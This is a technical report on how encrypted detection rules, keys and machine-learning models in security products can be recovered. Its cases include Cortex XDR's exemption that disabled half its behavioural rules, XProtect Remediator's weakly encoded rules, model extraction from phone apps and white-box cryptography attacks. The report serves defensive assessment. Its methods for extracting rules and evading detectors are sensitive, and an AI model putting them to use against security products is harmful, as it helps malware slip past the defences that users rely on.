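Overlapping rules protect against a gap in any one of them only if the gaps are independent. If half of all rules skipped exempt programs, and the exemption were spread among rules at random, the chance that three rules covering the same technique would all skip such a program would be one in eight. In the demonstration, none of the rules that would have blocked the copy fired, but this one success does not show how many techniques the exemption would have covered. InfoGuard Labs believes a malicious program started in this way could have done almost anything on the machine unnoticed, and Cyber Security News'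 *Researchers Decrypt and Exploit Encrypted Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC Rules* opens with the claim that attackers could bypass behavioural detection completely. Both claims go further than InfoGuard Labs' own figure of half the rules, which is safer to use.

Someone testing Cortex from outside would have had little chance of finding this exemption, so the encryption had been hiding something valuable. But it also hid the exemption from customers. An administrator who could read the rules would probably have asked why one condition disabled half of them.

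### Disclosure and repair

InfoGuard Labs reported the problem on 28 July 2025. Its usual 90-day deadline for publication was 26 October. On 11 August, Palo Alto's director of offensive security asked for more time and for more details of how the researchers had decrypted the rules. At a meeting on 1 September, Palo Alto proposed releasing a fix in February 2026, and InfoGuard agreed, to protect customers from abuse of the exemption. On 24 February, 211 days after its report, InfoGuard asked for a final date and learned that the fix was already out, in agent version 9.1 and content update 2160. InfoGuard published its findings on 13 March.

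Customers could not have learned about the problem from the release notes. Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XDR and Traps Content Update Release Notes (Version 2160)* (2026) give compatibility and better coverage as the reasons for changing the behavioural rules, and mention neither keys nor exemptions. Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XDR and Traps Content Update Release Notes (Version 2150)* (2026), published one day earlier, use the same wording.

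A Palo Alto spokesperson quoted by Cyber Security News listed "rotating encryption keys, removing informative log lines, and obfuscating decryption strings" and recommended version 9.1 of the agent or later. The article prints the statement twice, once with update 2150 and once with 2160; InfoGuard's account supports 2160. All three measures make the rules harder to read. As quoted, the statement does not mention the exemption that put customers at risk.

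InfoGuard Labs examined the update and found that Palo Alto had removed the shared exemption, so a program can no longer evade all those rules at once. Most individual rules still have exemptions, and anyone who has read them can evade a particular rule much more easily. The old keys no longer work. One part of the key still comes from the same fixed text in the program, but the other part and the method of combining the two have changed slightly.

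The researchers had to read the new rules to establish this, and they had done so by 13 March, 17 days after the company published the update. The new keys and the obfuscation therefore kept the rules secret from this team for at most 17 days, though a newcomer might need longer because the team already knew the product well. Removing the exemption helps customers whether or not the rules are secret.

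It is less clear whether the exemption is gone from the rules for older agents. InfoGuard attributes the removal to agent 9.1 and update 2160 together, while the spokesperson attributed the improvements to the content update and only recommended the newer agent. Customers still running an older version should ask Palo Alto directly. The answer matters more now that the decrypted rules and demonstration scripts are public, as Cyber Security News reports.

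### Apple's XProtect Remediator

XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS, has three main parts. The first checks files against YARA rules that Apple stores as plain text. The second monitors how programs behave around critical parts of the system. The third, XProtect Remediator, is a set of scanners that find and remove malware, most of them each written for a single malware family. It replaced an older removal tool in the summer of 2022, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *What malware can macOS remove?* (2024).

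The Remediator's own patterns are stored inside its scanner programs, not in a readable file. A researcher known as Alden found them there in early 2024 and described the design in *The Secrets of XProtectRemediator*. Apple combines the pattern text with a short, repeating key, using the same bit-by-bit operation that joined the two parts of the split key in the previous section. Each scanner reverses this before its main code runs.

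This encoding is far weaker than AES. If a pattern begins 0110 and the key is 1011, the stored bits are 1101. Someone who guesses the beginning of the pattern can combine 0110 with 1101 to recover the key. Because the key repeats, a few correctly guessed characters are enough to decode the rest of the text. In practice nobody needs to guess, because the scanner contains the key. Alden calls the design a trick that malware authors have long used to hide their own code, and notes that anyone can trivially undo it by letting the program do the decoding.

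He extracted 75 YARA rules from 24 scanners, a few of which have none, along with network addresses and file locations associated with malware. The Eclectic Light Company, which follows macOS security closely, took the result as confirmation of its suspicion that the Remediator used YARA rules for at least some of its work.

The contents were less damaging than those of Cortex, as Alden doesn't report any exemption that would suppress detections. The rules describe malware that Apple already knows, so a reader learns which strings or instructions identify a particular family. The author of that malware could change them, but could also find out by trial that something in the file causes a detection.

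The extracted rules reveal which attackers Apple knows about and how much it knows, which trials would not easily show. Apple gives many of its scanners internal code names, so a scanner's name doesn't tell an outsider what it looks for. Using the rules, *The Secrets of XProtectRemediator* connects one scanner to the 2023 attack that spread malware through the telephone software 3CX, and another to related North Korean malware. A further rule might describe the spyware from Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones, though Alden is not confident of that. A group that develops spyware for a government could extract the rules on any Mac to check whether Apple has one for its program, without exposing a sample of its own.

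Even after the patterns were known, *XUnprotect* (Nakagawa, 2025), a Black Hat USA paper, described the Remediator's detection and removal mechanisms as not well studied. Apple writes the scanners in Swift and strips function names from the compiled programs. This made analysis "particularly challenging", and Nakagawa had to develop special tools for it. Anyone can get the patterns by undoing a weak encoding, but learning what the scanners do with them takes much longer because it requires understanding a large amount of compiled code, even though Apple didn't encrypt it.

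### Microsoft Defender's signature files

The signature files of Microsoft Defender, the scanner built into Windows, do not depend on a hidden key. Researchers who have studied them describe them as compressed and signed. Compression makes the files unreadable in a text editor, but the methods for reversing it are public. Outsiders still need time to work out how Microsoft arranges the records inside, and what they learn stays valid until Microsoft changes the format.

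Because Microsoft signs the files, someone who understands every record still can't produce a modified file that passes the signature check. An assessor who finds encrypted rules, as in Cortex, should also ask whether the vendor signs them.

Microsoft has less to gain from an embedded key than a company that sells to selected businesses, because every Windows user has a copy of Defender and criminals do not need a fake company or a stolen login to get one. Without an embedded key, Microsoft gives up the delay that an unfamiliar scheme would cause each time it changed. Anyone who knows the format can read a new rule as soon as it arrives, which could be serious if the rule covers an unpatched flaw. Unusually for a security vendor, Microsoft also writes the patches for Windows, so it can release the rule and the patch together. For flaws in other companies' software, it faces the same problem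 TippingPoint did.

It is hard to tell whether this openness has harmed Defender. Criminals also test their malware against it, since it is free and available to everyone, and the effect of that testing would be difficult to separate from the effect of readable rules.

### Language models and the cost of analysis

Whether a vendor can rely on delay depends on how long the analysis takes, so the cut from weeks to days that Elze reported matters. In that work, the model mapped the program, summarised its parts and compared versions, while a person checked the results and made the judgements.

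This division of labour limits the saving. In an invented example, an analysis takes 21 days, 18 for mapping the program and three for checking. If a model cuts the mapping to one day, the total falls to four days, but a faster model could not bring it below three unless the checking also became quicker. The amount of human validation therefore matters as much as the speed of the model.

Elze also found that the same procedure worked on antivirus products, EDR agents and security appliances with only small adjustments. He attributes this to the products' similarity, since they all have to balance catching malware against avoiding false alarms. Analysing one product therefore makes the next easier to analyse, even if a different company made it. In some products, a single decryption turns hundreds of behavioural rules into readable source code.

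Version comparison deserves particular attention from vendors. The Cortex release notes mentioned only compatibility and coverage, but anyone with both versions of the rules could see that a shared exemption had been removed. They would then know exactly what to try against machines that had not yet received the update.

InfoGuard Labs provides some independent support. Besides its work on Cortex, it used language models in 2026 to examine SEPPmail, an email security appliance common in German-speaking countries. The team extracted the source code and had both AI agents and its own testers audit it. In less than an hour, the audit produced promising candidates for serious vulnerabilities, along with some false alarms. Several of the candidates turned out to be real. This doesn't show how long it would take to extract rules from a product like Cortex, because readable source code is much easier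 to work with than a compiled endpoint agent, and finding vulnerabilities is a different task from extracting rules.

Neither company timed the same task with and without a model, and both employ experienced specialists. These accounts are good evidence that models now speed up such people considerably. Elze also claims that models make this work accessible to people without years of experience with the products, which is plausible, but he doesn't test this in his article.

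Defenders can also use models to make programs harder to understand. In April 2026, Elastic Security Labs, whose parent company publishes its own detection rules, described a continuing arms race between models that reverse-engineer programs and models that obfuscate them.

### How long the secrecy lasts

A simple calculation shows what a shorter analysis does to a vendor who counts on delay. Suppose the vendor replaces its detection content every R days and an outsider needs E days to recover each new version. If E is smaller than R, the current version is secret for its first E days and readable for the remaining R − E. If E is larger, the vendor replaces the version before anyone has read it, so it is secret for all R days. The share of time during which the current content is unknown is therefore

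share = min(E, R) / R

If a vendor ships a new version every 28 days and an outsider needs 21 days to extract each one, the current version stays protected for 21/28, or 75%, of the time. If the outsider needs only two days, that share falls to 2/28, or about 7%, even though the vendor has changed nothing and the cipher is as strong as before.

Updating more often usually helps a vendor less than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that the outsider has to start again with each version. If that were true and the outsider needed two days, a new version every two days would keep the content secret all the time. Security vendors already update at about this pace. Palo Alto, for example, published two updates to Cortex on consecutive days in February 2026.

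The outsider has to work out the scheme only once. If the vendor keeps the same scheme, E is 21 days for the first version and practically zero for all later ones. Changing only the key helps little if the new key is in the same place, because the method that found the old key will find the new one too. To get the full benefit of an update, the vendor has to change the scheme enough that the outsider must work it out again.

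The table compares a vendor who does this with every release and one who keeps a single scheme for 13 releases, or 364 days.

| Days needed to work out the scheme | Content unknown, new scheme every 28 days | Content unknown, one scheme for 364 days |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 36% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.5% |

The second vendor loses more secrecy by keeping its scheme for a year than it does to language models. Even if breaking the scheme takes 21 days, with no speed-up from the models, the content is readable for more than 94% of the year.

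Cortex is probably closer to the second vendor. The rules that InfoGuard Labs examined date from 18 June 2025, and the update with the new keys appeared 251 days later, on 24 February 2026. InfoGuard reported that the keys seemed the same across versions, which suggests but does not prove that they did not change in between. If so, an outsider who began on the first day and needed 21 days could have read the current rules for about 92% of that period, and one who needed two days could have read them for more than 99% of it.

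The calculation also overstates the vendor's protection because most rules carry over from one version to the next. Suppose a product has 1,000 rules and each release changes 50 of them. Someone who has read the previous version already knows 950 of the rules in the new one, so only 5% are unknown to them during the 21 days before they recover it. Averaged over the 28 days, the unknown share is 75% of 5%, or less than 4%. The delay therefore protects little besides new rules, such as one for a recent vulnerability.

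However, the formula assumes that somebody is always trying to extract the content. Few attackers may bother to take a product apart when they can run it and watch for alarms, as the operators in the earlier cases did. If there is only a one in five chance that a capable attacker is working on the product, a two-day analysis and a 28-day cycle leave the content unknown to attackers for about 81% of the time on average, instead of 7%. This lower chance probably describes smaller products well, but the vendor can't observe it, and a single analyst can change it for everybody by publishing the results.

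### Why vendors may still be slower

Vendors can use language models to examine their own products, which Elze accepts as a fair counterpoint. They would have an advantage because they have the source code, build records, data from customers' machines, and testing facilities. An outsider has to reconstruct much of this from a compiled program.

He nevertheless expects attackers to act faster, for reasons that have little to do with the tools. An attacker can use a discovery as soon as it works, while a vendor has to assess the report, write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else, test it with a few customers, and release it in stages under its support contracts. He estimates that attackers can go from discovery to use in days, while vendors take weeks or quarters to protect their customers.

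The Cortex case fits this description, with 211 days between the report and the fix, against at most 17 for InfoGuard to read the repaired version. But the two periods involved different kinds of work. The exemption was presumably there to prevent false alarms from legitimate software, so before removing it Palo Alto had to make sure that about half its behavioural rules would not start blocking that software. Some of the vendors' slowness protects customers from failures in their own security software, such as the faulty CrowdStrike content update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate.

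Other delays are harder to justify. In a separate post, InfoGuard Labs describes a weakness in Cortex's remote support function, which it reported on 30 September 2025. Palo Alto replied in January 2026 that its product team had known about the issue for more than a year and had fixed it through content updates. InfoGuard retested the agent with new content on 23 February and found that the abuse was still possible. Delivery cannot have caused the delay, because Palo Alto was publishing content updates on consecutive days that week.

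Vendors could check exemptions before release without reverse engineering, because they wrote the rules themselves. A vendor can count how many rules each exemption disables and consider whether an ordinary user could meet its condition. A single condition that disables half the rules is easy to find this way, and a program could run the check before every update.

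## Why a detector is exposed while it runs

InfoGuard Labs read Cortex's behavioural rules before it knew the key, because the agent had already decrypted them for its own use. Palo Alto could not have prevented this by hiding the key better. A detector that runs on the customer's machine needs its rules there in usable form, and the customer can read them while it runs.

### Three premises

The argument applies to any detector that works offline, and it has three premises:

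1. The endpoint reaches its verdict without outside help.
2. To reach a verdict, something on the endpoint must use the detection logic in a form that works.
3. Whoever controls the endpoint can inspect what is in use there.

Together they imply that whoever controls the endpoint can recover the detection logic.

A vendor can avoid this conclusion only by making one of its premises false, or at least less true. If the vendor's servers make the decision, the endpoint no longer decides alone. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that even an administrator is not supposed to be able to read, is meant to prevent inspection. Obfuscation and white-box cryptography only weaken the premise about usable form, because the processor can still run the logic, though a person finds it laborious to understand or extract. Vendors who publish their rules accept the conclusion and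 look for protection elsewhere.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result, so a detector could in principle run without decrypting its logic. Nayan and colleagues consider it far from practical for real applications because of its overhead. Even without that overhead, it would not protect an offline detector in the usual arrangement, where the result is encrypted under the same key as the model. The endpoint must decrypt the result to know whether to block a file, so it needs the key, which also decrypts the model.

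Only the parts of a detector that the endpoint uses are exposed. The vendor can keep the training data, analysts' notes and original source code. The exposed parts are also not always readable. Cortex's rules were recovered from memory as readable source text, but a neural network is recovered as a long list of numbers, and a compiled rule as machine instructions that somebody has to interpret. The argument shows that recovery is possible, but experiments are needed to measure how much effort it takes.

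### From encrypted file to verdict

When a product with an encrypted model starts, it reads the encrypted file from disk, obtains the key and decrypts the model into a memory buffer. It then passes the buffer to an inference engine, the library that carries out the model's calculations. The engine usually rearranges the weights into its own layout for speed. The product then runs each new file through the feature extractor and the engine to produce a score.

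| Stage | What is in memory | Does a reader need the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | Encrypted bytes | Yes |
| Decryption | The complete model, as the vendor built it, and usually the key | No |
| Loading into the engine | The engine's copy of the weights, often with the decrypted file still beside it | No |
| Scoring | The features of the file under test, the weights and the intermediate results | No |
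| Verdict | The score, the threshold and any exemption that applies | No |

Hiding the key improves only the second row, and only partly. If the product uses white-box cryptography, someone reading memory may not find the key, but decryption still outputs the unencrypted model. The same is true if the key can't be exported from a security chip.

In the toy detector, decryption turns the 16 scrambled bytes back into 2, 1, −3 and 0.5. To score the file with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the processor multiplies 2 by 2, adds 1 and subtracts 3. A careful programmer could erase the decrypted block and fetch each number only when the calculation needs it, but the numbers would still pass through the processor at every verdict. The exemption for the business partner is exposed in the same way, because the product has to compare the file's origin with the partner's name or something derived from it.

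*Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains why standard engines make the loading step particularly easy to study. Unlike ordinary software, which ships as machine instructions, a neural network usually ships as a file describing its layers and weights, which a separate engine reads. Only a few engines are in wide use and most are open source, so anyone can look up how a model enters the engine and what format it has at that point. The vendor has to decrypt the model by then, because the engine expects it unencrypted. A vendor can avoid this by writing its own engine, but must then maintain it on every kind of processor its customers own.

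The vendor could also keep the decrypted model in memory as briefly as possible. Nayan and colleagues measured AES decryption on a Pixel 6 phone at about 0.02 seconds for a 1 MB file. At that speed a 20 MB model takes 0.4 seconds, so a machine that scored 10,000 files a day and decrypted the model for each one would spend more than an hour a day on decryption. A laptop would be faster, but the vendor would still have good reason to decrypt once and keep the result. A short exposure helps mainly against accidents. Operating systems sometimes copy memory to disk, for example when memory runs short, a laptop hibernates or a program crashes, and the copy can include a decrypted model that the vendor never saved. A short exposure helps little against the machine's owner, who can pause the product while the model is decrypted.

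### Recovering models from running phone apps

Most measurements of how often this works concern phone apps, and the apps in the larger studies date from 2023 or earlier. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) found that 1,468 of 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores ran machine-learning models on the phone. They identified encrypted models by measuring how random the bytes in each file looked. In 602 of these 1,468 apps (41%), the models had no encryption, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy them. Developers in the Chinese stores encrypted their models more often than those on Google Play, which explains the spread between stores mentioned earlier.

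The researchers then selected 82 apps that appeared to encrypt their models, ran them on their own phones, and searched memory for the decrypted versions with simple, widely available techniques. They allowed two hours per app. They never got the machine-learning function to run in 53 apps, often because the app required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the remaining 29. They give the rate as 66%, but 18 of 29 is 62%.

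The rate falls to 22% when measured against all 82 apps. The higher rate better shows whether encryption protects a model in use, since an app that never loads its model provides no evidence about that. The lower rate is closer to what an attacker with two hours per app could expect. Sun and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if standard software could read the result as a valid model and its size matched that of the encrypted file. They also found the same 18 models in 347 apps, because many developers license models from the same few suppliers. Recovering one model therefore exposed other products that used it, even if their developers had made no mistake.

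Of the 15 recovered models that the researchers describe individually, 12 were still in memory, whole and decrypted, after the app had finished with them. Developers could have prevented this by overwriting the buffer as soon as the engine had read it, which takes very little work. The researchers recovered the other three at other moments, such as during loading or decryption, so overwriting would have reduced the exposure but not eliminated it.

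Extra layers of encryption add steps before the model reaches the engine, but the engine still receives it unencrypted. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too, yet the researchers found six decrypted models in its memory. Another app encrypted both the model and the code that ran it, which blocked the researchers' usual method, but they recovered the model by searching the app's whole working memory.

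The app closest to this report's subject was a malware detector. It used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, with more than a thousand features such as the permissions an app requests. The developer encrypted the features but not the model file, apparently reasoning that the model is useless without knowing what its inputs mean. That is sensible, but the product has to decrypt the features before the model can use them, and the researchers read them from memory. They argue that an attacker could now reuse the model or evade it, but they do not report doing either.

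Sun and colleagues contacted 12 vendors and heard back from five. One had not known that its models could leak. Another was waiting for hardware that could protect its models. A third assumed that malicious users might eventually extract some model data, but not in a practically useful form. The replies suggest that several vendors had no better way to protect their models, however they viewed the risk.

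### Using a model without recovering it

The DeMistify tool reused models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular Android apps without extracting the decrypted weights or a key. It finds where an app's ordinary code calls the machine-learning component and runs the component from there. In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues counted an app as a success when this produced the same answer as the app's normal operation on an input they had chosen.

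They also broke the result down by how the app stored its models, which shows what encryption contributed.

| How the app stored its models | Apps | Apps reused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted, in a standard format | 401 | 274 | 68% |
| In a format that common tools cannot read | 1,025 | 940 | 92% |
| Encrypted | 85 | 38 | 45% |

(The third column adds up to 1,252, two more than the total they report.)

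An unusual file format gave no protection against this kind of reuse, because the app itself can read the format. Apps with encrypted models resisted it more often, but the reason is unclear. The researchers examined 50 of the failures by hand and found incomplete analysis of the app's code, wrongly guessed parameters, missing models and inputs they could not supply, such as heart recordings. They do not list encryption as a cause. The sample had only 85 apps with encrypted models, and the difference may come from the type of app that encrypts its models.

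The overall figure of 83% is probably somewhat high, because the team had discarded candidates that crashed or had no recognisable machine-learning function, leaving 1,511 apps. The app list also dates from September 2021. Still, automatic reuse at anything near this rate matters to a security vendor, because criminals who test malware against a product need only its output.

An attacker who reuses a model can also train a copy of it. The researchers ran up to 24,000 face images through one app's smile detector and trained substitute models on its outputs. Of the images they altered to fool the substitute trained on 24,000 images, 42% also fooled the original, compared with 11% for the substitute trained on 3,000. A remote service could have limited the number of queries, but attackers can query a model on their own phone as often as they like.

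### The gap between research and practice

Nayan and colleagues tested whether published attacks work on apps the attacks' inventors had not chosen. They gathered about 210,000 Android app packages published from 2020 onwards, containing 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct. They could copy 49% of all the models, and 34% of the distinct ones, straight from the packages. The share rose over the period, even though more defences had become available.

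Recovering encrypted models from memory went much worse. The team used the tool from Sun and colleagues' study, which it knew because Ruimin Sun is an author of both papers. The tool could handle the formats of only 27 distinct encrypted models. The team tried ten of these, picked at random, and recovered no complete, useful model. Some apps could not run under the analysis tool, some never started their machine-learning function, and some, as before, demanded a phone number or bank account from a particular country. When a model did load, the team struggled to tell where in memory it began and ended.

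The sample is very small, so this result only weakly contradicts the earlier one. If the true success rate were the 22% that Sun and colleagues achieved across all the apps they tried, ten attempts in a row would fail about one time in twelve. None of the attempts failed because a model remained encrypted while the app used it. An app that will not run under an analysis tool may have been built that way as a defense, but requiring a bank account has nothing to do with protecting a model. The experiment is good evidence that memory extraction takes skilled work on each app and does not scale well, but weak evidence that a determined person would fail with one particular app.

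In a May 2026 review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues repeat the point that memory extraction often fails on real apps, but they base it on Nayan and colleagues' work, so it is not independent confirmation. The review's introduction mentions 71 studies, but only 61 remained after selection, and 17 of those deal with attacks. The review is useful mainly because it shows that the headline percentages measure different things. The 83% for DeMistify refers to running an app's model on demand, the 49% from Nayan and colleagues to copying a file, and the 99% from a third study to rebuilding 18 well-known models from compiled code, so ranking them would not show which products are safer.

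### SafetyCore: a recent model without encryption

In November 2024 Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android system service that checks images for nudity and similar content. Google Messages uses it to blur such images and show a warning. The check runs on the phone so that private pictures do not have to leave it.

Guyomard and colleagues, who work at the French company Skyld AI, argue in general terms that anyone with privileged access to a phone can intercept a model as it loads. They found SafetyCore's model by examining the files SafetyCore had downloaded, but Google had not encrypted the model, so this finding is not evidence that encryption fails.

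Google had stored the weights as 8-bit integers, a common way of making models smaller and faster. Each integer *q* stands for a real number through a scale *s* and an offset *z* that are also in the file:

weight ≈ *s* × (*q* − *z*)

If the toy detector used *s* = 0.05 and *z* = 10, it would store its weight of 2 as 50, because 0.05 × (50 − 10) = 2. Rounding loses a little precision, but anyone with the file can convert the integers back. The researchers did this so they could calculate which small changes to an image would raise or lower the model's score.

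They counted both recovering the model and using it to change what a real phone displayed as successes. After they altered three harmless pictures so slightly that a person would hardly notice, Google Messages on a Pixel 6 blurred the pictures behind a warning. They say the same method can make an explicit picture pass unblurred, but they did not demonstrate this for ethical reasons. They give no success rate for either attack. The three examples are not enough to support their claim that the filter can be bypassed completely for any image.

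Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe REOM, a 2024 tool that converted 93% of 244 models used on phones into a form that allows such calculations. Attacks with the converted models succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks that treated the models as closed boxes. For image models, then, extracting the weights directly can make evasion much more reliable.

An attacker has less freedom to alter malware than to alter an image. A picture looks the same after tiny changes to thousands of pixels, while changing a single byte can break a program. Guyomard and colleagues note that the method suits images and sound better than text, where small changes are harder to make. An attacker can still learn from a recovered malware model which features count and how much, as with the weights of the toy detector, but has to find a way to change those features without breaking the program.

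### Antivirus signatures in memory

The only public test among these that involved a full antivirus product is several years older. *All Your Docs Are Belong To Us*, published by Objective-See, a maker of free Mac security tools, examined the Mac version of Kaspersky's antivirus program in November 2017. Press reports had blamed Kaspersky's software for finding classified American documents and sending them to Russia. The researcher wanted to know whether a signature could make an antivirus product look for such documents, and warned readers not to conclude that Kaspersky or any other company had done this.

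Kaspersky shipped its signatures compressed and encrypted in its own format, but the researcher found the text of the industry's standard test signature in readable form in a cache file the installed product kept on disk. Others had written programs to decrypt an earlier version of the format, but these ran only on Windows and were probably out of date. The researcher decided not to work on the format or the key, because the running scanner held the signatures unencrypted in memory, along with the routines that applied them.

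Some of these signatures contained small pieces of executable code, which the product decrypted and loaded into itself, so the researcher had to interpret machine instructions. For one signature, he could draw on a published book that had already described it. He then changed the text this signature looked for, editing only the copy in memory, and the product flagged a harmless document, a passage from *Winnie the Pooh* to which he had added a secrecy marking.

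Signing the updates would not have prevented that last step, because the altered rule existed only in the running scanner's memory, where a check at loading time could not detect it. The change would have disappeared when the program restarted, but an intruder on somebody else's computer may not need it to last longer.

### Security products that defend themselves

An ordinary phone app does little to keep its user out, but security products have the tamper protection described earlier. On Windows, approved antivirus vendors can run their services as protected processes, whose memory other programs cannot normally read even with administrator rights. Many products add checks of their own. The simple methods used in the phone studies are therefore a poor guide to the effort needed to extract a model from a current endpoint product. Vendors' private formats add to that effort. Nayan and colleagues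 point out that memory extraction depends on knowing what a model looks like in memory, which rules out uncommon frameworks.

In another respect, a security product is easier to study than a phone app. The phone researchers had to drop most of their sample because they could not get the models to run, whereas a scanner starts when the machine boots and examines every file it encounters. InfoGuard Labs read Cortex's rules in memory despite the product's protections against tampering.

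Self-protection works best against someone who controls less of the machine than the product does. The owner of a test machine controls all of it, including the layers underneath the operating system. If the product runs in a virtual machine, as it did in most of the attackers' laboratories described earlier, the hypervisor can read all of the virtual machine's memory, and a defence running inside cannot prevent this. The product can detect that it is in a virtual machine, but it can hardly refuse to run there, because so many of the vendor's customers use virtual servers.

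Published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers write about the products they manage to read and seldom about the ones they give up on. The Kaspersky case in 2017 and the Cortex case in 2025 show that recovery from memory happens in security products, but not how often it fails. Nobody seems to have measured this across a range of endpoint products the way Sun and colleagues did for phone apps.

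## Hiding the key or the model inside software

An offline detector has to use its rules on the customer's machine, where the customer can watch it run. However, a program can use a secret in a form that people find very hard to interpret. Cryptographers have tried to hide keys this way since 2002, and researchers working on phone apps have more recently tried to hide whole models.

### A key spread over lookup tables

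White-box cryptography is designed to protect keys from an attacker who can read the program, run it as often as they like, and see and change any value in memory while it runs. Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002) introduced the idea in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation*. Their program never holds the key in memory because they worked it into a large set of tables beforehand.

Ordinary AES software often uses tables too. *Revisiting and Evaluating Software Side-channel Vulnerabilities and Countermeasures in Cryptographic Applications* (2019) describes a version that replaces the arithmetic in each round with lookups in eight tables of 256 four-byte entries, 8 KB in all. These tables are the same for every key, and the program mixes the key in separately. The key therefore has to be in memory, and an attacker who sees which table entries the program reads can infer it.

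Chow and colleagues moved the key into the tables. The four-bit key from the earlier example, 1011, shows how. Suppose a cipher combines four bits of data, *x*, with the key *k* bit by bit (written ⊕), and then replaces the result using a public substitution table S. The vendor can do both steps in advance for all 16 values of *x* and ship a single table:

T(*x*) = S(*x* ⊕ *k*)

The key no longer appears in the table, but it is easy to find. An attacker can search for the entry equal to S(0000), which is at position 1011 because 1011 ⊕ 1011 = 0000, and that position is the key. The designers therefore scramble the entries with a random shuffle, which the next table in the chain undoes before performing its own step. There are 16! (about 2 × 10^13) ways to shuffle 16 values, and for every possible key, one of them produces exactly the table the vendor shipped. An attacker can therefore learn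 nothing about the key from a single shuffled table.

For full AES-128, the tables take up about 770,000 bytes, and the program makes roughly 3,100 lookups for each 16-byte block. A 20 MB model has 1.25 million blocks, so decrypting it takes nearly four billion lookups, or several seconds on a typical processor. A vendor can save time by using the tables only to decrypt a short ordinary key, which then decrypts the model, but this puts the ordinary key in memory.

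### How attackers get the key back

The shuffles protect each table on its own, but the attacker has all the tables. In 2004 Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi showed that combining the tables of a whole round cancels most of the shuffles. Their attack recovered the key in about 2^30 steps, which takes an ordinary computer minutes. Other cryptographers proposed repairs, but later attacks broke those too.

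Bos, Hubain and colleagues (2016) found a way to recover keys without understanding the tables. Their *Differential Computation Analysis* adapts an older method for reading keys from smart cards by measuring power consumption. The attacker runs the white-box program on many inputs and records its memory accesses. To test a guess for one byte of the key, the attacker works out one bit that AES would produce internally if the guess were right, then sorts the recordings into two groups by that bit. The groups look alike on average if the guess is wrong, but usually differ somewhere if it is right, because the shuffles are too small to remove every statistical trace of the original value. A byte has 256 possible values and the key has 16 bytes, so the attacker tests 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128.

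Attackers have also borrowed fault attacks from hardware, in which they deliberately disturb a calculation and compare the wrong result with the correct one. *Faulting original McEliece's implementations is possible* (2023) notes that hardware methods applied to software often bypass obfuscation, so a break that might have taken days or weeks can take less than a day.

The WhibOx contests tested white-box designs in public. Designers submitted source code containing a hidden AES-128 key, and anyone could try to extract it. In the 2017 contest, attackers broke all 94 submissions, most within a day, though the strongest lasted 28 days. In 2019, three of 27 programs survived until the contest ended, but Goubin, Rivain and Wang published attacks that broke all three the following year.

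Someone attacking a product must first find the white-box code inside a large compiled program, a step the contestants could skip. A vendor can also generate fresh tables for every release with almost no effort, though the same attack works on all tables made by the same method.

### Copying the program instead of the key

An attacker may not need the key. Chip designers face much the same problem as security vendors, because they encrypt designs that the customer's design software has to decrypt. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) examines how that software protects its keys. It separates two goals of white-box cryptography, preventing key extraction and preventing "code lifting", where the attacker copies the decryption program and uses it as it is. The paper warns that a scheme secure only against key extraction "might not offer any security at all."

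In a security product, the 770,000 bytes of tables decrypt every update just as the 16-byte key would. Some designers make the tables enormous so that copying them is awkward. This can help against an intruder who has to smuggle them out of a victim's network, but not against a customer who received them with the installer. A vendor can also make the tables work only with the rest of the product, but an attacker can then run the whole product and read the decrypted rules from memory.

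Hidden keys make forgery harder, because someone who has only the decryption tables would normally have to recover the key before encrypting altered rules. Signing the updates is still more reliable.

### What theory rules out

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no general method can hide everything about every program. The result is narrower than its reputation. It concerns a very strong promise called the virtual black box, under which having the obfuscated program is no more useful than being able to run the original on chosen inputs. For every efficient attacker A who reads the obfuscated program O(P), there must be an efficient simulator M that can only submit inputs to P and see the outputs, such that

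Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] ≈ Pr[M^P = 1]

where the difference between the two probabilities is negligible.

The proof constructs programs for which this fails. Take two long random secrets, α and β. One program outputs β when its input is α, and 0 otherwise. A second program takes a program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Someone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can feed the first to the second and get 1. Someone who can only submit inputs has no code to feed in and practically no chance of guessing α, so they cannot tell this pair from a similar pair in which the first program always outputs 0. Barak and colleagues then merged the two into a single program.

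The theorem therefore rules out an obfuscator that keeps the promise for all programs, but it doesn't show that any particular detector is impossible to hide. It also doesn't rule out weaker promises. The best known, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees only that nobody can tell which of two equally long programs with identical behaviour was the original. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2020 how to achieve this under well-studied assumptions, but their construction is far too slow for practical use. The theorem doesn't apply to obfuscation that only slows an analyst down, which is the kind vendors sell and use.

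Even a perfect virtual black box would let an attacker run the detector on any file, which is enough to test malware against it. Under reasonable assumptions, cryptographers do know how to hide the contents of some simple programs, such as one that accepts a single secret input and rejects all others. Password checks work this way, and so can some detection rules.

### Rules stored as hashes

A rule can store the hash of the file or string it detects. The product then hashes each file or string it scans and compares the results. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse a sound hash function such as SHA-256, so someone reading the rule has to guess inputs and hash them until one matches. The protection depends on how many inputs are plausible.

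| What the rule hides | Possible inputs | Time at a billion hashes a second |
|---|---|---|
| One name from a list of a million companies | 10^6 | 1 millisecond |
| Any string of up to eight lowercase letters | 2.2 × 10^11 | under 4 minutes |
| Any five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10^20 | about 3,200 years |
| Any five consecutive words in a billion words of text | at most 10^9 | 1 second |
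| A file of 1,000 arbitrary bytes | about 10^2408 | never |

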